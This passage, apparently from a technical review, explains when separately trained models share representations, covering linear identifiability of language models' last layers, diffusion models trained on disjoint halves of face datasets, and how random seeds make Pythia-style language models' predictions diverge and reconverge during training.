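For example, suppose two models always give the same probabilities, and each has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Model 1 has the output vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for the reference token "cow", so its hidden state consists of the log-odds of "cat" and "dog" against "cow". If the probabilities after some context are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its hidden state has to be (ln 6, ln 3), or about (1.79, 1.10). Model 2 has the output vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (1, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "cow", so its hidden state for the same context has to be about (1.79, −0.69). The first number is the same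 in both models, and model 1's second number is the sum of model 2's two numbers. The same rule converts the hidden state for any other context.

Because the theorem allows any amount of stretching, equal predictions don't guarantee a high CKA score or a high nearest-neighbour overlap.

### The diversity condition

The proof requires *d* linearly independent difference vectors, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The output vectors of the tokens must differ from one another in every direction of the representation space, so that any change in the hidden state changes some prediction. This takes at least *d* + 1 tokens. GPT-2 easily has enough, with 50,257 tokens and a hidden state of 768 numbers in its smallest version. Having enough tokens doesn't guarantee that their vectors differ in every direction, but Roeder and colleagues argue that random initial weights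 make an exact failure vanishingly unlikely.

A spam filter with two labels and a hidden state of 100 numbers fails the condition. It has only one difference vector, so its predictions depend on only one direction of the hidden state. The other 99 dimensions can contain anything, such as the length of the email or random noise, without changing the probabilities. Two such filters can therefore assign the same probabilities to every email even if no linear map connects their hidden states.

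In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) handle such cases by removing from each hidden state the part that has no effect on its inner products with the output differences, and doing the same for the output vectors. They show that two models make identical predictions exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts that remain. The number of dimensions that remain, which they call the effective complexity, depends only on the predictions. The result also covers models whose hidden states differ in length. If the smallest GPT-2, with 768 numbers in each hidden state, and the largest, with 1,600, made identical predictions, the larger model's predictions could depend on at most 768 dimensions of its last hidden state.

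*All or None* also examines which geometric patterns models with equal predictions must share. One well-known pattern is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such differences between output vectors are parallel, in the directions that affect predictions, exactly when one pair's log-odds are the same multiple of the other's in every context. This condition depends only on the predictions, so if one model has the pattern, every model with equal predictions has it too.

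Models that make the same predictions also share some patterns in their hidden states. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a passage, and the relevant part of the new hidden state is a linear function of the hidden state for the passage alone. A linear classifier applied to the passage's hidden state can then reproduce the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Every other model with the same predictions also has this linear relationship, provided that the relationship lies in the part of the representation that affects predictions. The models need not share patterns that depend on other directions.

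Marconato and colleagues point out that real models are more regular than this theorem requires. Researchers often find parallel differences by plotting whole vectors along their directions of greatest variance. If the directions that don't affect predictions contained large arbitrary values, those values would dominate the plots and hide the pattern. So either the diversity condition holds in these models, or some inductive bias of training keeps those values small.

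### Nearly equal predictions can hide different representations

In practice, predictions never match exactly. Marconato and colleagues note that a model of this form gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, so it can't exactly match a population of texts in which some sequences never occur. Sampling error also makes two trained models' predictions differ. We therefore need to know whether models with nearly the same predictions have representations that are related by a nearly linear map.

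For KL divergence, it doesn't. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is as small as we like, while no linear map connects their hidden states. In two dimensions, the construction works as follows:

- Give model 1 four tokens whose output vectors have the same length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each context's hidden state has length 1 and lies closest to the vector of its most likely token.
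- Make model 2 by swapping the vectors for the west and south tokens.
- Rotate the hidden states of all contexts that favour either of these tokens by a quarter turn, so that each keeps its old angle to its favoured token. Leave all other hidden states where they are.
- Increase ρ. Both models become more certain of the same token in every context, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The hidden states don't move.

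Two contexts can have almost identical hidden states in model 1, on either side of the border between north and west. In model 2, the first hidden state is unchanged, but the second is a quarter turn away. No continuous function, and therefore no linear map, can separate arbitrarily close points in this way.

The KL divergence stays small because it weights each difference in log-probability by how likely the token is, so changes among unlikely tokens barely affect it. For example, if a context's hidden state in model 1 is 20 degrees north of west and ρ = 10, both models give the west token a probability of about 99.7%. Model 1 gives most of the rest to north, about 0.25%, while model 2 gives it to south and leaves north with less than one part in 100 million. The KL divergence for this context is about 0.03 nats, and doubling ρ lowers it to less than 0.0002. In the identifiability proof,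 by contrast, the log-odds of unlikely tokens determine the hidden state just as much as those of likely ones.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated their construction and compared the two models' representations using the mean canonical correlation. This score pairs linear combinations of the two models' coordinates so that they correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. It is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the representations and 0 if they have no linear relationship. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

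This leaves a gap in the sampling argument, which bounds the KL divergence between models trained on two halves of the data. However small the divergence between language models with different seeds or data, it can't by itself guarantee similar hidden states. But the construction relies on models that are nearly certain of one token in every context, and natural text often allows several continuations. When several tokens have substantial probability, a small KL divergence forces their log-odds to agree. Nielsen and colleagues reply that often only a few next tokens are plausible, which leaves the log-odds of tens of thousands of others almost unconstrained.

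They also looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each classifier's last hidden state had only two numbers. The images of each class formed a cluster. In one training run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that equally accurate models can have different representations. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1 nats, almost as large as the loss. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also limits which clusters can be neighbours at the same time, and a larger hidden state would relax that constraint.

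### Distances that do control the representation

A distance between predictions can bound the difference between representations only if it gives enough weight to unlikely tokens. The 2025 paper proposes the log-likelihood variance distance. For each token, this distance rescales both models' log-probabilities so that the log-odds against a reference token have a standard deviation of 1 across inputs. It then measures how much the gap between the two rescaled values varies from input to input. The distance is the largest such variation over the tokens, or over the inputs when inputs and tokens swap roles, with a small extra term for differences in scale.

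If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2*d*ε, on a scale where 0 means that they match after a linear change of coordinates and 1 means that they are unrelated. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2*d*). That limit is 0.25 for a hidden state of two numbers (*d* = 2), but about 0.00065 for one of 768 numbers (*d* = 768). Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

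The distance may still be a useful measurement where it doesn't guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, using hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and 20 random seeds for each width. Wider networks had a smaller average distance between their predictions and more similar representations, and both quantities varied less between pairs. Large networks may therefore have an inductive bias towards agreement that the theorem doesn't require.

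A simpler distance comes from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are another name for the token scores. After shifting each model's logits to average zero for every context, the logit distance D is the square root of the average, over contexts, of the summed squared differences between the two models' logits. It yields the bound

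mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(*d*μ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the *d* directions open to them. If some direction of the hidden state has almost no effect on the predictions, μ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. A model can thus satisfy the diversity condition so narrowly that its predictions hardly constrain its representation.

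The 2026 paper also shows that KL divergence can bound the logit distance if every token always has at least some minimum probability τ:

D² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · KL

With GPT-2's vocabulary, τ can't exceed 1/50,257, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. At a divergence of 0.05 nats, the bound would allow D² to exceed one million. The researchers prove that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors, so a better proof won't make the bound useful here.

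They compared the two measures through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a trained teacher's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher and others minimised a distance between logits. On a synthetic task with seven labels, all the students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but the KL students' representations had a mean canonical correlation of 0.58 with the teacher's, against 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the KL students scored about 0.52 and the logit students about 0.76 to 0.77, with accuracies of 48% and 49% respectively. On a set of synthetic bird images, a linear classifier using the KL students' representations predicted attributes such as crest colour barely better than chance.

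Part of the dissimilarity in these results may come from incomplete training rather than from the measure. On the synthetic task and the bird images, the students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Still, ordinary language-model training amounts to minimising KL divergence from the population, so the guarantee that comes with matching logits doesn't apply to it.

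### Trained models and their middle layers

In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, agreement at the last layer improved as conditions approached those of their theorem. They trained pairs of networks to match patches from the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images. The linear similarity within a pair rose during training, and also rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data and perfect training, but not how quickly real models should approach it.

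They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For each pair of models, they reduced the hidden states to their main directions of variation and computed canonical correlations. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than any of the three earlier layers they examined. All four models learned from the same collection of web pages, so the comparison doesn't show whether separate data would give the same result. But it suggests that what holds for the last layer may not hold for earlier layers.

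The proof doesn't cover those layers because nonlinear functions separate them from the output. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, by Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), contains what they describe as the first general result for internal layers. Their theorem applies to models whose final outputs already agree, and it requires that the layers above the one under study stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The two models' representations then match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²).

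When L is zero, the upper layers preserve distances, so two inputs are as far apart in the middle of the network as at its output. Since the two models' outputs agree, their distances between inputs in the middle also agree, and a rigid motion carries one set of points onto the other. The error grows quickly as L increases. If the upper layers change distances by up to 1%, the factor is 0.14, and if they change them by up to 50%, it is 1.12.

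Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, though they cite evidence that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. Language models may also violate it when different prompts lead to the same next word. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" both lead to "Paris", so the upper layers may bring together two hidden states that were far apart in the middle of the network. Experiments are therefore the main way to find out whether the middle layers of separately trained language models match.

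Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run arrives at it, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the position of an object in an image. The linear identifiability theorem concerns statistical identifiability, so even perfect agreement between two language models wouldn't show that they had recovered the structure of the world, which is what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes.

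The theorem also requires both models to share a vocabulary and to give the same probabilities in every context. An English model and a German model don't meet that requirement, so if a rotation connects their hidden states, linear identifiability can't explain it.

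## What happens when image generators are trained on disjoint halves of a dataset?

Image generators allow a direct test of the sampling argument. A researcher can train two of them on separate photographs, give both the same random noise and check whether they produce the same picture. Comparing their outputs avoids the problem of matching hidden states. Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 with face photographs, and later work has examined what causes the agreement and when it fails.

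### How a diffusion model makes an image

The models in these experiments are diffusion models, the dominant type of image generator. The core of a diffusion model is a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images. During training, the developer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a photograph x, which gives a noisy image y. The network f learns to make f(y) as close as possible to x in squared error. Many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, so the best possible denoiser outputs their average, weighted by how probable each is given y:

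f*(y) = E[x | y]

Suppose an image has a single pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and noise changes its value to 0.6. If σ is 0.5, either colour could easily have produced this value, and the best denoiser outputs about 0.60, a grey. If σ is 0.1, the pixel was almost certainly white, and the output is nearly 1.

To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise, moves it a small step towards the denoiser's output, and repeats this until little noise remains. The early steps, when noise is high, mostly determine the broad layout, and the later steps fill in detail.

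The best denoiser depends only on the noise level and the population of images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that a network's excess denoising error limits how far its learned distribution p_θ can be from the population distribution p:

KL(p‖p_θ) ≤ ∫ [MSE(f, σ) − MSE(f*, σ)] σ⁻³ dσ

Here MSE is the average squared denoising error, and the integral runs over all noise levels. A network that denoises perfectly at every level has therefore learned the population exactly. Nobody knows f* for photographs, so we can't compute the right-hand side. But two denoisers that are both close to f* must be close to each other, which we can check.

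Starting both models from the same noise makes them easy to compare, because the noise and the finished image consist of the same pixels, so both models use the same coordinates. Some older image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, instead turn a short random vector into an image. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating the space of these vectors changes which vector gives which image, but not the overall distribution of images. Two such models could therefore learn the same distribution and still produce unrelated images from the same vector, much as two language models' hidden states can differ by a rotation.

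### Faces from two separate sets of photographs

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. They first removed images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 so that near-copies of a photograph would not end up in both training sets. They then formed pairs of non-overlapping subsets of 1 to 100,000 images each, trained a network with 7.6 million parameters on each subset, and generated images from the same noise.

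With 1 to 100 training images, each network reproduced its own training photographs almost exactly, so the two networks in a pair produced different faces. With 1,000 images, the generated faces still resembled particular training photographs but had distorted regions. With 100,000 images, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble photographs in either training set.

To check for copying, the researchers compared each generated image with the training photograph most similar to it. As the training sets grew, the two networks' images became more similar to each other and less similar to their nearest training photographs. Copying can't explain this pattern, because copied images would most closely resemble the training photographs. The denoising errors also suggest generalisation. With 100,000 training images, a network removed noise equally well from new photographs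 and from those it had trained on.

The agreement wasn't perfect. For one starting noise, the two networks' intermediate images diverged about halfway through generation and ended as different faces. But the overall result also held for other images and another network. Two copies of a smaller network, with about 700,000 parameters, generated nearly identical bedrooms after each was trained on a different set of 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 × 32 pixels. Larger images needed more training data, but the requirement didn't grow in proportion to image size.

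Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to an inductive bias that favours patterns that oscillate along contours and across smooth regions. To test this explanation, they shuffled the pixels of every face in the same random way. The network performed much worse on the shuffled faces, even though the task is in principle no harder, since a perfect denoiser could undo the shuffle, clean the face and shuffle it again.

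Models trained on the same data provide a baseline. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, trained diffusion models independently on CIFAR-10 and found that they produced nearly indistinguishable images from the same noise. Models trained on disjoint sets seem to come close to this baseline, but the two experiments used different datasets, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the data and how much from the random seeds.

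Georgiev and colleagues also show that particular training images can matter. They identified the images that most influenced a generated picture and trained a new model without them. Given the same noise, the new model produced a substantially different picture. A random split usually leaves similar photographs in both halves, whereas targeted removal takes away many images that support the same feature.

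### A predictor that uses only the mean and covariance

Wang and colleagues asked how much the agreement depends on using a neural network. They divided FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, into two sets of 30,000 images at 32 × 32 pixels. They trained a UNet (a convolutional network) and a diffusion transformer on each set. Across 512 starting noises, images from models trained on different sets were closer to each other, pixel by pixel, than to the nearest training photographs. The agreement also held between the two architectures.

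They then replaced the network with a linear denoiser, the best one that multiplies the noisy image by a matrix and adds a constant. It uses the training photographs only through their average image μ̂ and their covariance matrix Σ̂, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together:

D(y) = μ̂ + Σ̂(Σ̂ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ̂)

The formula acts separately on each principal direction of Σ̂. These directions are pixel patterns that are uncorrelated with one another. Broad patterns such as overall brightness have a large variance λ, and fine textures have a small one. Along each direction, the denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the noisy image's deviation from the average. With σ² = 1, it keeps 90% in a direction with variance 9, where most of the deviation is probably real, and 9% in a direction with variance 0.1, where most of it is probably noise.

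Applying this denoiser at every noise level gives a formula for the finished image. If the starting noise x_T has standard deviation σ_T, the result is

x = μ̂ + Σ̂^½(Σ̂ + σ_T²I)^(−½)(x_T − μ̂)

The formula rescales the starting noise along each principal direction and adds the average face. Because 30,000 photographs are enough to estimate the mean and covariance accurately, the linear predictors from the two sets gave almost identical images. These images also resembled the neural networks' images, but looked worse at 64 × 64 pixels, especially around edges.

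When a starting noise gave images close to the linear prediction, networks trained on the two sets tended to agree more, but the correlation was only 0.24. Longer training runs give stronger support for a linear origin. The networks' images first approached the linear prediction and later drifted away from it, and as they drifted, networks trained on different sets agreed less. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the agreement comes from learning the shared mean and covariance. But the networks could also produce this pattern by gradually memorising their training sets.

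### Where two finite samples disagree

A covariance matrix estimated from a limited number of images contains sampling error, which affects the linear denoiser in two ways. The first is a systematic error. Averaged over possible training sets of *n* images, the denoiser behaves like one that knows the population covariance but treats the noise variance as κ instead of σ². This renormalised noise level is the solution of

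κ = σ² + (κ/n) Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + κ)

where the sum runs over all principal directions and λ_j is the population variance along direction *j*.

For example, suppose the images vary in 1,000 directions with variance 1 in each, and σ² is 0.5. A denoiser fitted to the whole population keeps 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, of every deviation. With 1,000 training images, the equation gives κ = 1, so the average denoiser keeps 50%. With 10,000 images, κ falls to about 0.53 and the average denoiser keeps 65%.

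In real photographs, the error mainly affects directions with low variance, where the denoiser removes real detail along with the noise and pulls the result towards the average face. Wang and colleagues found that neural networks trained on 3,000 faces also produced smoother images that looked more like the average face, and that the effect disappeared at about 30,000 faces. Models trained on the two halves share this error, so it doesn't reduce their agreement.

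The second effect is random variation between training sets, which makes the models disagree. Along direction *k*, the variance of the denoiser's output is approximately

Var ≈ κ²/(n − m) × λ_k/(λ_k + κ)² × Σ_j λ_j c_j²/(λ_j + κ)²

where c_j is the distance of the noisy image from the mean along direction *j*, and m = Σ_j λ_j²/(λ_j + κ)² measures how many directions the denoiser effectively has to estimate. The formula ignores error in the estimated mean and applies to typical combinations of image and direction.

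The middle factor determines which features the denoisers differ on most. It is largest when λ_k equals κ. If κ is 1, a direction with variance 1 has a factor of 0.25, while directions with variances of 100 and 0.01 both have a factor of about 0.01. Both denoisers keep almost the whole deviation in the high-variance direction and remove almost all of it in the low-variance direction. Errors in the estimated covariance matter most in between, where each denoiser keeps only part of the deviation. At high noise, the directions with variance near κ describe the broad shape of the face, so the linear denoisers differ most on that shape. At low noise, they differ most on fine highlights.

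The last factor is larger when the noisy image lies far from the average in directions of high variance, so some starting noises should give less consistent results than others. Wang and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction for finished images on UNets trained with 30,000 faces at 64 × 64 pixels. Across 1,000 starting noises, the predicted and observed disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.33. This is modest, but the prediction used only the population covariance and the number of training images.

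The disagreement between the neural networks was much larger than the linear theory predicts. A network can learn features that covariance doesn't capture, such as sharp edges, and its training adds further randomness. The mean and covariance may therefore explain why two networks produce broadly the same face, but not how closely the faces match in detail.

### Disjoint sets with different statistics

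If shared statistics cause the agreement, giving the two sets different statistics should weaken it. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking the FFHQ photographs along their second principal direction, the one with the second-largest variance. They took 3,000 images each from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking, and made a fourth set by combining images from the two extremes. The top and bottom sets have different means, while the middle and combined sets differ mainly in their spread along that direction. Two random sets with no images in common served as controls.

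Models trained on the deliberately mismatched sets produced much less similar images from the same noise than models trained on the random sets. The difference was especially visible between models trained on the top and bottom sets. It appeared in both architectures, and also in UNets trained on sets of 10,000 images built the same way.

This is the best evidence that agreement depends on representative samples of one population, because the random sets had no more images in common than the mismatched ones. It doesn't prove that matching means and covariances are enough, because ranking photographs along one direction may also separate them by background, lighting or pose, and a neural network can learn from those differences in ways that a linear predictor can't.

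### Disagreement close to a real photograph

Generating images from pure noise mainly tests whether two models agree on broad structure. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the original result with two networks trained on disjoint sets of 100,000 CelebA images. To test the networks on images much closer to real photographs, they then added a controlled amount of noise to 200 photographs and compared the directions in which the two networks moved each image.

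At a noise level of σ = 1, on a scale where pixel values range from 0 to 1, the directions were very similar. The similarity fell as the noise decreased, and at σ = 0.001, the lowest level tested, the average cosine similarity was only 0.55. The denoised images still looked alike because the networks changed them so little. But over repeated denoising steps, the two networks' images moved closer together at high noise and further apart at low noise.

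A cosine similarity of 0.55 is still far above chance, since two random directions in the space of these 6,400-pixel greyscale images typically have a similarity of about 0.01. The low-noise disagreement also doesn't contradict the original experiment, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues stopped generating at σ = 0.05, fifty times the lowest noise level that Pavlova and Wei tested.

At such low noise, the networks were also poor denoisers. A network trained on 100,000 images brought the photographs only slightly closer to the originals when the noise level was σ = 0.05, and moved them further away at lower levels. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in the two networks' errors. Networks trained instead to estimate the direction of increasing probability directly also diverged at low noise, but less sharply.

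The sampling argument implies that more data should reduce the disagreement, but the results only partly support this. The low-noise similarity fell towards zero for networks trained on 1,000 images or fewer, and levelled off at about 0.55 to 0.60 for those trained on 10,000 or more. If sampling error were the only cause, another tenfold increase in data should have clearly raised the similarity. Differences between random seeds may account for some of the remaining disagreement, and comparing two networks trained on the same photographs would help to separate the two causes.

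Pavlova and Wei also found that networks trained on small sets moved very noisy images in similar directions, even though they had memorised different photographs. Similar behaviour at high noise is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same distribution.

They used only CelebA and synthetic data. With the synthetic data, they could compare the networks with the correct answer. On points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral, networks trained on 100,000 examples tended to move towards the centre in straight lines instead of following the curve. This happened with all three training objectives the researchers tested, so models could agree without having learned the shape of the data correctly.

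### Shared noise during generation

Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated images with a procedure that adds a little fresh noise at every step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) note in a workshop paper, *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, that the original comparison gave both networks the same starting noise and the same sequence of added noise. To separate the two, they varied each kind of noise over 100 trials, using the published networks from the original experiment.

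The noise added at each step affected the images far more than the starting noise did. The average cosine similarity between two runs' images was 0.91 when the runs shared the added noise and 0.02 when they didn't. Among runs that shared the added noise, changing the starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89. Two networks with different starting noises but the same added noise had nearly identical intermediate images after about 20 of 250 steps, probably because each step removes some of the starting noise while the newly added noise accumulates.

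Emmerling and colleagues then replaced one fifth of the noise sequence at a time. Changes in the first or last fifth had less effect on the finished image than changes in the middle. Early on, the networks produced only coarse features common to many faces, and by the end, most features of the specific face were already fixed.

Shared noise can't fully explain why the models' images match. In the original experiment, networks trained on 100 images or fewer produced different faces even from the same noise. Wang and colleagues also found that models agreed when using a procedure that adds no noise after the start. The noise determines which image a model produces, but two models produce matching images from the same noise only if they have learned similar functions.

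Another result from the workshop paper is harder to reconcile with the usual interpretation. Emmerling and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of only 500 butterfly photographs each and generated images with a standard procedure. The butterflies again looked alike when both networks used the same added noise. The researchers conclude that two models can produce highly similar images even after training on small datasets. In the original experiment, even 1,000 faces were too few to produce such similarity.

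The two butterfly networks may have produced similar pictures without learning the population of butterfly photographs. They went through their training images only 50 times, compared with 1,000 times for the face networks, so they may have had too little training to memorise individual pictures. Wang and colleagues found that networks come close to the linear prediction early in training, so the two networks could produce similar pictures if their training sets had similar averages and covariances. The sets could also contain similar specimens. Emmerling and colleagues illustrate the match with example images but do not compare them with the nearest training photographs.

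Similar images from the same noise are therefore not enough to show that two networks have generalised. The evidence is stronger for the networks trained on 100,000 faces because their images were unlike the nearest training photographs and they denoised new photographs as well as the ones they were trained on.

### From images to text

The experiments support the statistical argument for predictions, but several parts of the comparison don't carry over to language models. Wang and colleagues note that most language models sample tokens one at a time, so no single starting noise determines the whole text. Giving two models the same random numbers doesn't solve this. Suppose a random number below 0.500 selects "yes" in model A and a number below 0.499 selects "yes" in model B. If the number is 0.4995, only model A chooses "yes", and every later prediction then depends on a different context.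 Two models with almost the same probabilities can therefore write quite different texts. It is better to give both models the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at each position.

The linear explanation is also specific to images. The average of many face photographs is recognisable as a face, and the covariance between pixels captures much of the broad structure of faces. Tokens are categories, so averaging their ID numbers would be meaningless. Word frequencies and counts of neighbouring words are closer equivalents to the image average and covariance, but they don't capture how a word depends on text far before it.

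Most of the image experiments also used small pictures of a single kind of subject. A general text collection covers far more subjects and includes facts that appear in only a few documents, so the figure of 100,000 photographs is weak evidence of how much text two language models would need to agree.

The largest gap in this evidence is that Kadkhodaie et al. and Wang et al. compared the models' outputs (denoised or finished images), not their internal representations. Two denoisers could produce the same face through different internal computations, just as two language models could make similar predictions through different computations.

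## What happens when language models are trained on split text?

Two language models trained on separate halves of a text collection will differ partly because of their random seeds. The split matters only if they differ more than models trained on the same text with different seeds.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Early work on seeds used BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2020 that copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds had similar test scores but generalised very differently. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models trained from scratch with different seeds.

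*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the public Pythia models, which predict the next token, to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs were trained on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English documents. Each run's seed determined its initial weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

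Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured their agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then settled at about 0.5. If the models choose each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. They suspect that the early peak is an artefact, because untrained models may all start with the same wrong default answer. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters also had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, so comparing just one pair of models can be misleading.

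Larger models vary too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight random seeds, each on 100 billion tokens. Their accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures how initial weights and data order affect variation between runs, using models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add and the last figure would be about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five models, but the pattern fits earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation between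 runs. Giving a model different documents also changes the order of its training data, so part of any disagreement between split models would probably appear even if they read the same documents in different orders.

### Agreement rises, falls and rises again

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the disagreement between seeds directly. They took five PolyPythias runs of each size and computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of every pair, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text from the Pile's validation set. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout training and found four phases:

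- Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, so the divergence between them is small and barely changes.
- From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is and largely ignore the context. Their predictions become much more alike.
- From step 256 to 2,000, the models begin to use context, and their predictions move apart sharply.
- After step 2,000, the predictions slowly become more alike again, at least in the larger models.

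The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models moved closer to the true distribution of text and further from each other. This is possible because they can correct different errors first. Suppose two models have learned only word frequencies. If one then learns to handle quotations and the other learns to handle lists, both improve, but their predictions now differ on quotations and lists.

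The last phase begins as the models get better at using patterns from earlier in the same text. Other researchers attribute this ability to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training, but the timing alone can't establish that.

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverged at all, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. But they were close together at the start because none of them had learned anything, whereas the final distance is between models that have all learned a great deal.

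The PolyPythias runs also contain an unplanned data split. Each run trains for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total, which is about one pass through the Pile. Two runs that shuffle the documents differently therefore train on mostly different text early on. After 2,000 steps, each has covered about 1.4% of the collection, and apart from duplicates, only about 1.4% of the text covered by one run has also been covered by the other. This overlap grows to half by the midpoint of training and to all of the text by the end.

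During the slow reconvergence, the shared text grows from almost none of the text to all of it. This may explain part of the reconvergence, but it can't explain all of it, because the shared text grows just as fast for the smallest models. Comparing these runs with others that have different initial weights but read the documents in the same order could separate the effect of shared text from other causes.

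### Common words and rare words

The divergence between seeds varies widely from token to token, which the averages don't show. In a list of sample tokens from Fehlauer and colleagues, it is 0.013 for "ptions", which is easy to predict after the start of a word such as "descriptions". It is about 0.41 for "whether" and 2.87 for the capitalised fragment "LEY". If these figures are in nats, 0.41 is roughly the divergence between a model that gives one of two options a probability of 90% and a model that gives it 48%.

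The models reached a high level of agreement on frequent tokens early in training and stayed there. On infrequent tokens, they were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. They also agreed more on function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words tend to be frequent, so the researchers fitted a regression that included token frequency, word type and model size, and its results supported the same conclusions.

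Under the sampling argument, models trained on different halves of the data should agree weakly on rare words because one half may lack the relevant documents. But these models had all seen the same documents by the end of training, and they still disagreed on rare words. A few examples are compatible with many predictions, and chance in training influences which one a model learns. If two models trained on split text disagree about rare names, we can't attribute that to the split until we subtract the disagreement that different seeds cause on the same names.

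Roughly the same four phases appeared when the models were tested on telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The MultiBERTs showed the last two phases, but their checkpoints started too late to show the first two.

### What seeds do to the hidden states

These results concern predictions. To study hidden states, van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers called probes to recover linguistic properties such as parts of speech, sentiment or the topic of a text. Across seeds, the probes recovered these properties about equally well and at similar points in training. The hidden states of different runs therefore contain similar linguistic information. But the researchers fitted a new probe to each model, so the result doesn't show whether the information has the same geometry in every model.

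*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares models by a profile of the attention associated with each token in a document. Average agreement was 0.82 across 225 pairs of PolyPythias models of equal size but different seeds. It was 0.97 between a model and its instruction-tuned version, so a new seed changed the profile more than instruction tuning did. Models from different developers, with different data and tokenizers, agreed at 0.76. The seed pairs were scored over longer stretches of text, so the 0.82 and 0.76 figures aren't directly comparable.

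Models trained with different seeds may also be more alike in coarse structure than in detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the attention heads of a small language model respond to different tokens. The maps from four seeds had the same large-scale layout but differed in smaller ways, and the researchers didn't investigate why.

### Shakespeare in eighty blocks

Li and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on the works of Shakespeare or on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They cut each corpus into 80 equal blocks and randomly assigned the blocks to two training sets, varying the overlap α between the sets while keeping their size constant. They did this with six seeds and compared the models' hidden states using CKA.

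The similarity between two models' representations rose roughly linearly with the overlap in their training data. This was true both on unseen text from the training corpus and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles that neither model had trained on, though similarity was higher on text from the training corpus. Image classifiers showed the same pattern, but the results for a small image generator were less regular.

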